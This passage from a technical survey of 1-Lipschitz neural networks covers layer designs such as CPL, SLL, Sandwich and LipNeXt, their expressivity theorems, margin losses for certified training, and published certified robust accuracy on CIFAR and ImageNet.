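where $\sigma$ is ReLU. The general rule for skip connections gives a bound of $1+2=3$, but the true constant is at most 1. The proof looks at the Jacobian,

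$$J=I-\frac{2}{\|\theta\|_2^2}\,\theta^\top S\,\theta ,$$

where $S$ is diagonal and contains the slopes of the ReLU units, all between 0 and 1. For any vector $v$ of length 1,

$$0\;\le\; v^\top\theta^\top S\theta v=\sum_i S_{ii}\,(\theta v)_i^2\;\le\;\|\theta v\|^2\;\le\;\|\theta\|_2^2 .$$

The eigenvalues of $\theta^\top S\theta$ therefore lie between 0 and $\|\theta\|_2^2$. Multiplying this matrix by $-2/\|\theta\|_2^2$ and adding the identity gives $J$, so the eigenvalues of $J$ lie in $[-1,1]$. Since $J$ is symmetric, its spectral norm is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, which is at most 1. This holds at every point where $f$ is differentiable, so $f$ is 1-Lipschitz.

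With one unit, $\theta=1$ and $b=0$, the layer is $x-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=-|x|$, which ordinary ReLU layers of norm at most 1 can't compute.

The proof uses the exact norm of $\theta$, but power iteration underestimates it. If the estimate is 5% too low, the lowest possible eigenvalue is $1-2/0.95^2=-1.22$, so the layer may magnify a change in its input by up to 22%.

The SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL) removes this risk. It comes from *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023), a paper that looks for a common framework behind designs with very different derivations. In its basic form, SLL replaces the norm with AOL's diagonal matrix $D$:

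$$f(x)=x-2\,\theta D^{-1}\sigma(\theta^\top x+b).$$

Diagonal matrices commute, so the Jacobian is $I-2MSM^\top$ with $M=\theta D^{-1/2}$. AOL guarantees that $M$ has norm at most 1, and the rest of the CPL proof applies unchanged. The full version adds a set of trainable scales inside $D$.

The Sandwich layer, which Wang and Manchester introduced in 2023, places the activation between two matrices. As Wei and colleagues write it,

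$$f(x)=\sqrt2\,A^\top\Psi\,\sigma\!\left(\sqrt2\,\Psi^{-1}Bx+b\right),\qquad AA^\top+BB^\top=I .$$

A version of the Cayley transform produces $A$ and $B$, and $\Psi$ is a diagonal matrix of positive scales, one per unit. The scales cancel in the Jacobian, which is $2A^\top SB$. To bound its norm, take unit vectors $u$ and $v$, and let $p=Au$ and $q=Bv$. Because $p_iq_i\le(p_i+q_i)^2/4$ and every slope is between 0 and 1,

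$$2\,p^\top Sq\;\le\;\tfrac12\|p+q\|^2\;\le\;\tfrac12\left(\|u\|^2+\|v\|^2\right)=1 .$$

The second step holds because the matrix $[A\ \ B]$ has orthonormal rows and so can't lengthen the combined vector $(u,v)$.

The two-unit network for $|x|$ has this form, with $A=(1,1)^\top/\sqrt2$ and $B=(1,-1)^\top/\sqrt2$. Like LipSDP, the Sandwich condition gives the network's exact Lipschitz constant of 1, but it doesn't require solving a semidefinite program because the layer satisfies LipSDP's condition automatically.

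### Optimizing on the orthogonal manifold

All the maps so far add work to every forward and backward pass in training. Another option is to store an orthogonal matrix $W$ directly and update it in a way that keeps it orthogonal. The orthogonal matrices form a curved surface, or manifold, in the space of all matrices, and an ordinary gradient step moves $W$ off it. For example, adding a skew-symmetric matrix with off-diagonal entries ±0.1 to the 2 × 2 identity lengthens every vector by 0.5%, and a thousand such steps would lengthen vectors about 145-fold.

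Given the ordinary gradient $G$, the update has two stages:

1. Remove the part of $G$ that points off the manifold. This leaves the projected gradient $g=G-W\,\mathrm{sym}(W^\top G)$, where $\mathrm{sym}(B)=\tfrac12(B+B^\top)$.
2. Move along the surface with $W\leftarrow W\exp(-\alpha\,W^\top g)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size.

The matrix $W^\top g$ is skew-symmetric, so its exponential is orthogonal, and so is the product of $W$ and that exponential. For a 2 × 2 rotation, the projection keeps only the change of angle. The second stage, called a retraction, can use the Cayley transform or the polar factor instead of the exponential.

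Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, use this method to train networks with up to two billion parameters. Computing a matrix exponential at every step would take too long, but large networks need small learning rates, around 0.001, so the exponent $E$ is usually small too. They therefore shorten the series according to the Frobenius norm of $E$:

| Frobenius norm of $E$ | Approximation of $\exp(E)$ |
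|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | $I+E+\frac12E^2$ |
| 0.05 to 0.25 | The same plus $\frac16E^3$ |
| 0.25 to 1 | The same plus $\frac16E^3+\frac1{24}E^4$ |
| 1 or more | Full exponential |

The additional work is at most five matrix multiplications per update.

For a rotation by an angle $a$, the shortest series multiplies lengths by $\sqrt{1+a^4/4}$. This factor is always above 1, so the stretching accumulates over steps. Within the first row of the table, it is at most $2\times10^{-7}$ per step, or 0.02% after a thousand steps. Hu and colleagues therefore compute a singular value decomposition at the end of each epoch and replace $W$ with $UV^\top$, the polar factor that LOT computes at every step.

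They also adapt Lookahead, which regularly moves the weights halfway back to where they were several steps earlier. Averaging two orthogonal matrices can break orthogonality (the average of $I$ and $-I$ is zero), so their version adds up the exponents of the recent steps, returns to the old weights and applies half of the sum. Removing either the correction or Lookahead lowered accuracy by about a point or less.

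The paper's pseudocode leaves out the step that makes the exponent skew-symmetric, although the update formula includes it. An implementation needs that step because without it the exponential is generally not orthogonal.

### Shifts in place of convolutions

Manifold updates work for matrices, but Brau and colleagues know of no retraction that acts directly on a convolution kernel and keeps the convolution 1-Lipschitz. LipNeXt avoids the problem by using no convolutions. It mixes the channels at each pixel with orthogonal matrices, and moves information between pixels only by shifting some channels by one position.

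Hu and colleagues justify the shifts with a theorem that a convolution with one channel and circular padding preserves length only if its kernel has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. A convolution with such a kernel shifts its input and may flip its sign.

To preserve length, a kernel must be perpendicular to every shifted copy of itself. A one-dimensional kernel with more than one non-zero entry fails this condition. When a copy is shifted so that its first non-zero entry lies over the last one of the original, the two overlap only there, so their inner product is not zero.

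The argument holds only if the image is at least $2k-1$ pixels wide for a kernel of width $k$, so that the copy can't wrap around and overlap again. The theorem as stated omits this condition and is false without it. The kernel $(2/3,\,2/3,\,-1/3)$ is a counterexample because it preserves length on a line of three pixels. For 3 × 3 kernels, the condition excludes only images less than five pixels wide or high, so it matters little in practice.

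A LipNeXt block computes

$$Z=\sigma\!\left(MR^\top\,\mathcal S\big(R(X+p)\big)+b\right).$$

Here $X$ is the input, $p$ is a learned value for each position, $R$ and $M$ are orthogonal matrices, and $\mathcal S$ shifts one sixteenth of the channels in each of four directions. The matrix $R$ determines which mixtures of channels move, and $R^\top$ reverses the mixing afterwards. If $\mathcal S$ shifted channels in only one direction, $R^\top\mathcal S R$ would be one of the steps BCOP uses to build its kernels.

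The activation $\sigma$ takes the absolute value of some channels and leaves the rest unchanged. After the last block, the network computes the Euclidean norm of each channel over all pixels. This pooling is also 1-Lipschitz, since the lengths of two vectors can't differ by more than the distance between them.

On CIFAR-10, removing the shifts cut ordinary accuracy from 85.0% to 62.2%. Shifting every channel instead cut it to 79.0%, perhaps because the network then loses information about where each feature was.

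### Memory, speed and numerical precision

Early comparisons couldn't separate the effect of a layer from that of the network around it. For example, *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* retrained SOC networks in the same setting as CPL, but the layers were too different to share an architecture. In 2024 Prach and others published a systematic comparison of memory use, speed and certified robust accuracy. Brau and colleagues cite it as evidence that the skip connection in CPL and SLL improves performance, but they don't rank the designs, because the best choice depends on the available memory and computing time, the architecture and the target radius. The 2024 comparison predates BRO and LipNeXt.

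Lai and colleagues later tested seven kinds of layer in the same type of network. Only two LOT layers or six Cayley layers fitted in memory, compared with twelve for BRO, SOC and SLL. Certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255 still varied by only two percentage points, and BRO was 0.1 points ahead of SOC.

Running times differed much more. The next table gives them for a ten-layer network on CIFAR-100, as multiples of BRO's time at the same width.

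| Initial channels | SOC, training | LOT, training | SOC, inference | LOT, inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 5.9 | 1.6 |
| 48 | 1.0 | 4.1 | 7.9 | 2.7 |
| 64 | 0.8 | 4.7 | 7.8 | 3.6 |

BRO was clearly faster at inference, but at the largest width it took longer to train than SOC. This fits the estimates above, in which the computation on BRO's weights grows with the cube of the number of channels. On the larger images of Tiny-ImageNet, LOT ran out of memory at 48 channels.

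In BRONet, the full classifier that Lai and colleagues built from these orthogonal layers, the first layer (the first seven on ImageNet) is an ordinary convolution under a Lipschitz penalty, which they found more flexible. The network's bound therefore also depends on accurate norms for those convolutions.

Hu and colleagues compared ImageNet training times on a machine with eight H100 processors. LiResNet is an earlier residual network that relies on penalties and power iteration.

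| Network | Parameters | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 5.3 |
| BRONet | 86 million | 10.5 |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 8.9 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 17.8 |

The smaller LipNeXt has about twelve times as many parameters as BRONet but takes 15% less time per epoch. Part of this speed advantage comes from number formats. LipNeXt trains in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with two to three significant digits that modern processors handle especially fast. LiResNet sometimes overflowed in bfloat16 and needed 32 bits. BRONet's Fourier transforms require complex numbers, whose memory and computation requirements Hu and colleagues compare to those of 64-bit arithmetic.

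Low precision weakens the claim that the bound is exact. The proofs concern real numbers, and Brau and colleagues warn that at reduced precision, whether LipNeXt's constant is valid depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers differ by 0.4% to 0.8%, so an orthogonal matrix is only approximately orthogonal once rounded. A LipNeXt with 32 blocks applies 96 orthogonal matrices, counting $R$, $R^\top$ and $M$ in each block. If rounding raised every norm by 0.1%, the product of the norms would be about 10% above 1. A user can calculate upper bounds on the norms of the stored weights in higher precision, for example with Gram iteration, and divide the certified radius by their product.

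## What bounded networks can represent, and how they are trained for margin

Some kinds of 1-Lipschitz layers can't be combined to represent every 1-Lipschitz function. For example, ReLU layers with spectral norms of at most 1 can't compute $|x|$, because ReLU can shrink gradients.

### How ReLU loses slope

Suppose a network with one output has a gradient of length 1 at almost every input, as $|x|$ does. Backpropagation carries this gradient from the output back to the input, and no layer can lengthen it on the way, so every layer must preserve its length exactly. The last layer is a row of weights $w$ of length at most 1, and the activations before it multiply each $w_i$ by a slope $d_i$ between 0 and 1. This reduces the squared length by

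$$\sum_i(1-d_i^2)\,w_i^2 ,$$

which is zero only if every unit that affects the output has slope 1. A ReLU unit with slope 1 at almost every input never switches off, so it does nothing, and the linear layers on either side of it merge into one. Repeating the argument layer by layer, Anil and colleagues conclude that the whole network is linear. Their proof also covers tanh, the sigmoid and any other activation that treats each unit separately and has slopes between 0 and 1.

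The theorem rules out an exact $|x|$, but a deep network can approximate it on a bounded interval. In a network with two units per layer, the pair of signals moves in one direction as $x$ rises from 0 and in the opposite direction as $x$ falls from 0. To produce $|x|$, the network has to turn the second direction by 180° to match the first. One layer can turn it by a small angle $a$. A rotation brings the second direction almost parallel to one axis, and ReLU removes the small negative component along the other. This step multiplies the length of the second direction by $\cos a$ and leaves the first direction unchanged. After $n$ such layers, each turning the second direction by $180°/n$, the slope is 1 for $x > 0$ and $-\cos(180°/n)^n$ for $x < 0$. The slope for $x < 0$ is −0.61 with ten layers and −0.95 with a hundred.

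Anil and colleagues also found that adding layers improves ReLU networks only slowly. They trained networks to approximate a high-dimensional cone, a function with slope 1 almost everywhere. A perfect fit would score 1.

| Activation | 128 inputs, depth 3 | 128 inputs, depth 7 | 512 inputs, depth 3 | 512 inputs, depth 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| MaxMin | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
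| FullSort | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The same loss occurred in classifiers. On MNIST, a ReLU network with a Lipschitz bound of 10 reached Jacobian norms of only about 8 on the training images, while a sorting network came much closer to its bound. Tightening the bound also made ReLU networks keep more units active. In the worst case, about 10% of the units were active for every training image, so those units acted linearly on the training set.

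### Sorting activations

MaxMin and FullSort are both versions of GroupSort, an activation that divides the units into groups and sorts the values within each group. MaxMin uses groups of two, and FullSort puts all the units in one group. As long as the order of the values stays the same, sorting is a permutation, which preserves every length, so the gradient loses nothing. With MaxMin, two matrices of spectral norm 1 are enough for the absolute value:

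$$|x|=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,(1,\,-1)\;\mathrm{MaxMin}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{bmatrix}x\\-x\end{bmatrix}\right).$$

*Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) notes that sorting can also reproduce ReLU. Pairing a unit with a constant 0 gives $\max(x,0)$ without raising any norm. A MaxMin network with twice as many units can therefore compute anything a norm-bounded ReLU network can. FullSort and MaxMin are equally expressive, because a series of pairwise swaps can sort a whole list, but Anil and colleagues found that FullSort was often harder to train.

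The choice of weight matrices matters as well as the activation. Anil and colleagues trained three-layer critics to estimate the Wasserstein distance between MNIST digits and the output of a generative network. A 1-Lipschitz critic can only underestimate this distance, apart from sampling error, so a higher estimate is better. ReLU with spectral normalization gave an estimate of 0.95. Replacing ReLU with MaxMin raised it to 1.36, while keeping ReLU but using matrices with all singular values near 1 gave 1.40. Making both changes gave 2.16.

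### The approximation theorem

Anil and colleagues prove that norm-bounded MaxMin networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with one output, to any accuracy, on a closed and bounded set of inputs. The proof relies on two facts. First, given two points and a value for each, some network takes those values if they differ by no more than the distance between the points, and a linear function is enough for this. Second, if these networks can represent two functions, they can also represent the maximum and minimum of those functions.

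Let $g$ be the target and $\eta$ the permitted error. Fix a point $x$, and for every other point $y$ choose a network that agrees with $g$ at both. Each network is below $g+\eta$ near its $y$, so we can choose finitely many whose minimum is below $g+\eta$ everywhere and still equals $g$ at $x$. This minimum is above $g-\eta$ near $x$, so we can choose finitely many points $x$ for which the maximum of the corresponding minima is within $\eta$ of $g$ on the whole set.

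To compute a maximum, the construction runs two networks side by side and sorts their outputs. Duplicating the input corresponds to the column $(1,1)^\top$, which has an $\ell_\infty$ norm of 1 but a spectral norm of $\sqrt2$. The theorem therefore limits the $\ell_\infty$ norm of every matrix after the first, although it can measure the input in any $\ell_p$ norm. In 2019 Anil and colleagues left open whether networks with spectral norms of at most 1 are also universal, though they had found no function that such networks failed to approximate in practice.

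The theorem doesn't limit the depth. *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks* (2019) contrasts this with the classical theorem for unconstrained networks, which needs only two layers.

### Residual ReLU networks and several outputs

Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, show that ReLU can be universal if the layer has a skip connection. They use the convex potential layer, $x-\tau W^\top\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx+b)$, with $\|W\|_2\le1$ and $0\le\tau\le2$. For $W=(-1,1)/\sqrt2$, $b=0$ and $\tau=2$, it computes

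$$(x_1,x_2)\mapsto\big(x_1+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),\;x_2-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)\big)=(\max,\min),$$

which is MaxMin. The rest of the proof can follow the same route as for sorting networks.

Their first theorem lets both width and depth grow and puts no limit on the norm of the first linear map, as long as the whole network is 1-Lipschitz. Existing networks of this type limit that norm to 1, so the theorem doesn't show that they are universal. The second theorem has explicit limits on every layer and needs only $d+3$ units per layer for $d$ inputs. Its proof uses the fact that every continuous piecewise linear function is a maximum of minima of linear functions plus constants. In the construction, $d$ units keep a copy of the input, which the network uses to compute one linear piece at a time. Two of the other units compare each new piece with the current minimum, and the last holds the largest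 minimum so far.

The linear maps between these residual layers may increase Euclidean length, but they are bounded in another norm, which is the maximum of the sizes of the three extra signals and the Euclidean length of the stored input. The whole network is still 1-Lipschitz in the Euclidean norm.

The theory is less complete for functions with several outputs. Anil and colleagues extend their theorem to these functions in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. In the Euclidean norm, Murari and colleagues prove that residual networks can approximate any such 1-Lipschitz function, but the approximating networks need not be 1-Lipschitz themselves. Murari and colleagues leave enforcing this bound to future work.

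When a separate scalar network computes each of $m$ outputs and each has Lipschitz constant $K$, the Euclidean constant of the combined network can be as large as $\sqrt m\,K$ (*Deep backward multistep high-order regression methods*, 2026). Ten identical outputs reach this limit, which is $3.16K$. Bounding outputs separately reduces a classifier's certified radius by much less. If every class score is 1-Lipschitz, the difference between two scores changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, so a margin $M$ gives a certified radius of $M/2$. A jointly 1-Lipschitz network with the same margin gives $M/\sqrt2$, which is 1.41 times as large for any number of classes.

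### Decision boundaries

A classifier's predictions depend only on the order of its scores, so dividing all the scores by the network's Lipschitz constant makes the network 1-Lipschitz without changing any prediction. Béthune and others used this argument in 2022 to show that 1-Lipschitz networks can represent the same decision boundaries as any other Lipschitz classifier.

The argument works even with the product bound, which is the loosest. Dividing an ordinary ReLU network's scores by this bound gives a network that satisfies the layerwise limits and makes the same predictions. The limits therefore don't restrict which predictions a network can make, but they do restrict the robustness that can be certified, because the certificates are only as good as the product bound.

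For two classes, the ideal score is the signed distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. This function is 1-Lipschitz, and its certified radius equals the true distance at every input. Brau and colleagues call a network designed to have this property a signed distance classifier. The gradient of the signed distance has length 1 almost everywhere. By the theorem of Anil and colleagues, a norm-bounded ReLU network without skip connections can therefore compute the signed distance exactly only if the boundary is flat.

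If a Lipschitz limit doesn't restrict the boundary, the trade-off between accuracy and robustness has to come from elsewhere, and Béthune and others locate it in the loss. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy. For two classes and a margin $M$, counted as negative if the answer is wrong, it is

$$T\ln\!\big(1+e^{-M/T}\big),$$

where $T$ is a temperature, normally 1. If $T$ is large compared with the margins, this is close to $T\ln2-M/2$, so training maximizes the average margin. It will then turn a correct answer into a wrong one, at a cost of 0.4 in margin, to gain 0.5 on an image that was already safe. If $T$ is small, the loss is close to $\max(0,-M)$, which penalizes only wrong answers and asks for no margin at all. Lowering $T$ to 0.1 has the same effect on the decision boundary as raising the allowed Lipschitz constant from 1 to 10.

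### Limits on the margin

Training images of different classes are far enough apart to allow much larger margins than networks achieve. In *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) prove that if images of two classes are always more than $c$ apart, some function with Lipschitz constant $2/c$ classifies all of them correctly with a radius of $c/2$. The function equals 1 at each image of one class and −1 at each image of the other, and reaches 0 at a distance of $c/2$. They found that 95% of CIFAR-10 images are at least 4.58 from the nearest image of another class. That would allow a radius of 2.29, about 16 times the common test radius of 36/255.

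This function memorizes the training images and is 0 almost everywhere else, so Huster and colleagues expect it to do badly on new images. However, they found that real bounded networks seem to underfit. The networks' certificates were similar on training and validation images, and adding capacity or training time hardly improved the training certificates.

#### Layerwise bounds in the ℓ∞ norm

Huster and colleagues blame the layerwise bound, and they prove a limit for ReLU networks in the $\ell_\infty$ norm that holds at any depth. Along a line through the input space, they add up the sizes of all the changes in a function's slope, plus the absolute value of the slope at each end. This total is $2+1+1=4$ for $|x|$ and 2 for a straight line of slope 1. A linear layer multiplies the largest total among the units by at most the layer's $\ell_\infty$ norm, and ReLU never increases a unit's total.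 A network with product bound $k$ therefore has a total of at most $2k$, so every ReLU network that computes $|x|$ has a product bound of at least 2. A zigzag with slopes of ±1 and nine turns has a total of 20, so any ReLU network that computes it has a product bound of at least 10, although the zigzag's Lipschitz constant is 1.

Huster and colleagues extend the limit to the Euclidean norm by assuming that $\|W\|_2\le\|W\|_\infty$, which is false for the column $(1,1)^\top$. The Euclidean limit is also false. The ten-layer network described above has a product bound of 1, but its slopes of −0.61 and 1 give a total of at least 3.2.

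The limit comes from combining layerwise bounds with ReLU, even in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. A network that sorts the pair $(x,-x)$ instead of applying ReLU, then keeps the larger value, computes $|x|$ with layer norms of 1. The paper's conclusion calls for a family of networks that can represent any Lipschitz function with a tight bound. Anil and colleagues supplied one for functions with a single output later the same year.

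#### The law of robustness

Another limit depends on the number of parameters. Bubeck and Sellke's "law of robustness" concerns a model with $p$ parameters that fits $n$ noisy labels on inputs with $d$ coordinates, scaled to a length of about 1. Its Euclidean Lipschitz constant must be at least of order

$$\sqrt{nd/p},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. With as many parameters as examples, the constant is at least of order $\sqrt d$. It can stay near 1 only if the model has about $nd$ parameters.

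The proof assumes that the inputs come from a distribution on which any Lipschitz function is nearly constant for most inputs when $d$ is large, and that small changes to the parameters change the model only slightly. Dirksen and colleagues point out that the result covers only the Euclidean norm. They also describe it as requiring an exact fit, so it might not apply to approximate training. But the theorem as usually stated requires only that the training error fall below the level of noise in the labels.

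The law also limits certified radii. Suppose a 1-Lipschitz score for two classes fits every training label with a radius of at least $r$. Dividing the score by $r$ and clipping it to $[-1, 1]$ gives a function with Lipschitz constant $1/r$ that fits the labels exactly, so $r$ can be at most of order $\sqrt{p/(nd)}$. The memorizing function of Huster and colleagues is consistent with this limit because it stores every training image, which for CIFAR-10 means about 154 million numbers (50,000 images of 3,072 values each). A classifier can also avoid the limit by not fitting the incorrect labels of mislabelled images.

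### Losses that ask for margin

A loss for certified training has to decide how to divide a limited supply of margin among the images. To certify a radius $\varepsilon$, a network needs a margin of $\kappa=\sqrt2\,L\,\varepsilon$, which is 0.2 for $L=1$ and $\varepsilon=36/255$. The most direct choice is the hinge loss,

$$\sum_{j\ne t}\max\big(0,\;\kappa-(F_t-F_j)\big),$$

where $t$ is the true class. It is zero once the image has the required margin over every rival.

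Anil and colleagues trained MNIST classifiers with this loss in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, using a Lipschitz constant of 1,000. MaxMin networks reached higher accuracy and larger margins than ReLU networks. In this norm, the margin has to exceed $2L\varepsilon$ to guarantee robustness, not $L\varepsilon/2$ as the paper states. A hinge margin of 100, one of their settings, therefore certifies a radius of 0.05.

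Prach and Lampert use a smoother loss. They subtract an offset $\xi$ from the true class's score and then apply cross-entropy with a temperature. For two classes this gives

$$T\ln\!\big(1+e^{(\xi-M)/T}\big),$$

which approaches the hinge loss with $\kappa=\xi$ as $T$ shrinks. Certificate regularization, from a 2022 paper by Singla and others, instead subtracts a reward $\gamma\max(M,0)$ from ordinary cross-entropy.

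Two other losses use the network's current Lipschitz bounds. GloRo, which Leino and others introduced in 2021, adds an artificial class that stands for "not certified". If $k$ is the predicted class and $L_{kj}$ bounds the Lipschitz constant of $F_k-F_j$, the score of the extra class is

$$F_\bot=\max_{j\ne k}\big(F_j+L_{kj}\,\varepsilon\big).$$

The prediction is certified at radius $\varepsilon$ when $F_k$ exceeds the artificial class's score. Training applies cross-entropy to all the classes, including the artificial one, so it raises the true class's score above the others.

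GloRo's extra class reflects only the most threatening rival. EMMA, a later loss by Hu and others, adjusts every rival's score before computing cross-entropy:

$$-\ln\frac{e^{F_t}}{e^{F_t}+\sum_{j\ne t}e^{F_j+L_{tj}\varepsilon_j}} .$$

The offset differs by class. Usually $\varepsilon_j$ is the radius already certified against class $j$, clipped to $[0, \varepsilon]$, so the required margin grows as the network improves.

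Lai and colleagues start from Prach and Lampert's loss and multiply it by a factor that shrinks as the network becomes more confident. If $p_t$ is the probability of the true class after applying the offset and temperature, their logit annealing loss is

$$-T\,(1-p_t)^\beta\ln p_t .$$

The next table compares these losses on three images in a two-class problem with $L=1$ and a required margin of 0.2. Each entry is the rate at which the loss falls as the margin grows, which measures how strongly training acts to increase that image's margin. The losses that use these parameters have them set to $\xi=0.2$, $T=0.1$, $\gamma=0.5$ and $\beta=2$.

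| Loss | Certified, margin 0.5 | Correct but uncertified, margin 0.1 | Hopeless, margin −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Hinge | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cross-entropy with offset and temperature | 0.05 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Cross-entropy with certificate regularization | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| GloRo | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| EMMA | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Logit annealing | 0.0003 | 0.77 | 1.00 |

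The losses differ most on the certified image. Certificate regularization has a larger gradient there than on the hopeless image, while the gradients of the hinge loss and logit annealing are almost zero. As a hopeless image's margin falls further, every entry in the last column approaches 1, so a mislabelled image keeps affecting the weights throughout training.

The entries for GloRo and EMMA depend on the scale of the scores, which can change during training if the network's constant isn't fixed at 1. With $L=10$, the certified image would have a margin of 5 but the same certified radius, and both losses would push it with a strength of only 0.05.

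#### Evidence from ablations

Lai and colleagues compared the distributions of certified radii from three losses on CIFAR-100. Ordinary cross-entropy gave a median radius of 0.258 and a variance of 0.073. Certificate regularization raised the median to 0.275 but also raised the variance to 0.100, as we would expect from a loss that keeps enlarging margins that are already large. Logit annealing gave the highest median, 0.284, with a variance of 0.080.

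They explain the benefit with a theorem about Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a family of functions can fit random labels. If the complexity is low, networks that give every training image a large margin must also have a low error rate. Their upper limit on the complexity is $L/\tau$ times the average length of an input, where $\tau$ is the desired margin. An image with 3,072 pixel values around 0.5 has a length of about 28, so with $L=\tau=1$ the limit is about 28. The margin loss in the theorem never exceeds 1, so this limit doesn't constrain the error rate, and the evidence for logit annealing comes from the experiments.

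The table shows how many percentage points each network gained or lost when Lai and colleagues trained it with logit annealing. The last three columns give the change in certified robust accuracy.

| Network and data | Ordinary accuracy | Radius 36/255 | Radius 72/255 | Radius 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet-M, CIFAR-10 | +0.7 | +0.8 | −0.7 | −2.0 |
| BRONet-L, CIFAR-10 | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.1 | −0.5 |
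| BRONet-L, CIFAR-100 | +0.7 | 0.0 | +0.5 | +1.1 |
| BRONet, ImageNet | +0.5 | +1.2 | +2.1 | +2.1 |
| LiResNet, CIFAR-10 plus 4 million generated images | −0.3 | 0.0 | +0.9 | +1.1 |

On CIFAR-10 without generated images, the smaller BRONet gained at the smallest radius and lost at the largest, which is consistent with a loss that stops rewarding margins beyond a moderate size. On ImageNet the gains were largest at the two larger radii, and LiResNet also gained at those radii on CIFAR-10 when generated images were added. Lai and colleagues argue that the loss helps most on harder datasets, where a bounded network has the least spare capacity. But the generated images also make the training data more varied, so the CIFAR-10 results can't separate this explanation from an effect of the additional data.

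## Accuracy and certified robustness of bounded image classifiers

In most published comparisons of bounded classifiers, researchers train a network on a public set of labelled images and report two percentages for the test images: clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images that the network classifies correctly, and CRA at a chosen radius. CRA cannot exceed clean accuracy and falls as the radius grows.

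Researchers usually test these classifiers on one or more of four datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images of 32 × 32 pixels, in 10 and 100 classes respectively. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes and images of 64 × 64 pixels. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training images, which networks usually receive at 224 × 224 pixels.

The radii are measured in Euclidean distance, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Papers on Lipschitz networks use 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. Papers on randomized smoothing usually include a radius of 1.

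### Published results

Hu and colleagues compare LipNeXt with earlier networks on CIFAR-10. The last three columns give CRA in percent.

| Network | Parameters | Generated training images | Clean accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | No | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | **49.0** |
| SLL | 236 million | No | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
| LiResNet | 83 million | No | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
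| BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5 | 71.2 | **59.2** | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | **85.0** | **73.2** | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | Yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

Bold marks the best result among networks trained without generated images. The best network depends on the radius. AOL has the lowest clean accuracy in the table, but it has the highest CRA at radius 108/255 among networks trained only on real images.

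For comparison, *LIPSHIFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) lists a CRA of 58.3% at 36/255 for a small BCOP network from 2019. It also gives 65.8% for the SLL network that Hu and colleagues list at 64.8%, so a one-point lead in such tables means little.

On CIFAR-100, the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt has 57.4% clean accuracy and 44.1% CRA at 36/255. On Tiny-ImageNet it has 45.5% and 35.0%.

The ImageNet results cover two very different radii:

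| Network | Parameters | Generated training images | Clean / CRA at 36/255 | Clean / CRA at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 45.6 / 35.0 | 18.8 / 14.2 |
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3 / 37.6 | Not reported |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3 / 40.7 | Not reported |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9 / 40.3 | 40.2 / 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | **57.0 / 41.2** | **41.0 / 22.4** |

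Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each radius, with a loss that targets radii up to 1.5 times the test radius, so no single network has both 57.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% CRA at radius 1. Training for the larger radius lowered the 2-billion-parameter network's clean accuracy by 16 percentage points.

The LipNeXt paper describes its model as 3 points better than prior work at a radius of 36/255, but that is its lead over a later version of LiResNet. BRONet trained with generated images is only half a point behind LipNeXt and has less than a twentieth of the parameters. As of October 2026, LipNeXt's results appear to be the highest published for deterministic certificates on these datasets.

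### Width and depth

To study the effect of size, Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt networks on 400 of the ImageNet classes. Nearly all the parameters are in two square matrices per block, so doubling the number of blocks or multiplying the width by $\sqrt2$ doubles the number of parameters. The table gives CRA at radius 1.

| Parameters | Wider networks (32 blocks) | Deeper networks (width 2,048) |
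|---|---|---|
| 64 million | 22.9 | 22.4 |
| 128 million | 24.5 | 24.7 |
| 256 million | 26.2 | 26.2 |
| 512 million | 28.2 | 26.9 |
| 1 billion | 30.0 | 26.8 |

Each doubling achieved by widening the network adds 1.6 to 2.0 points, with no sign of levelling off. When the doubling comes from added depth instead, the gain starts at 2.3 points and falls to zero by the end.

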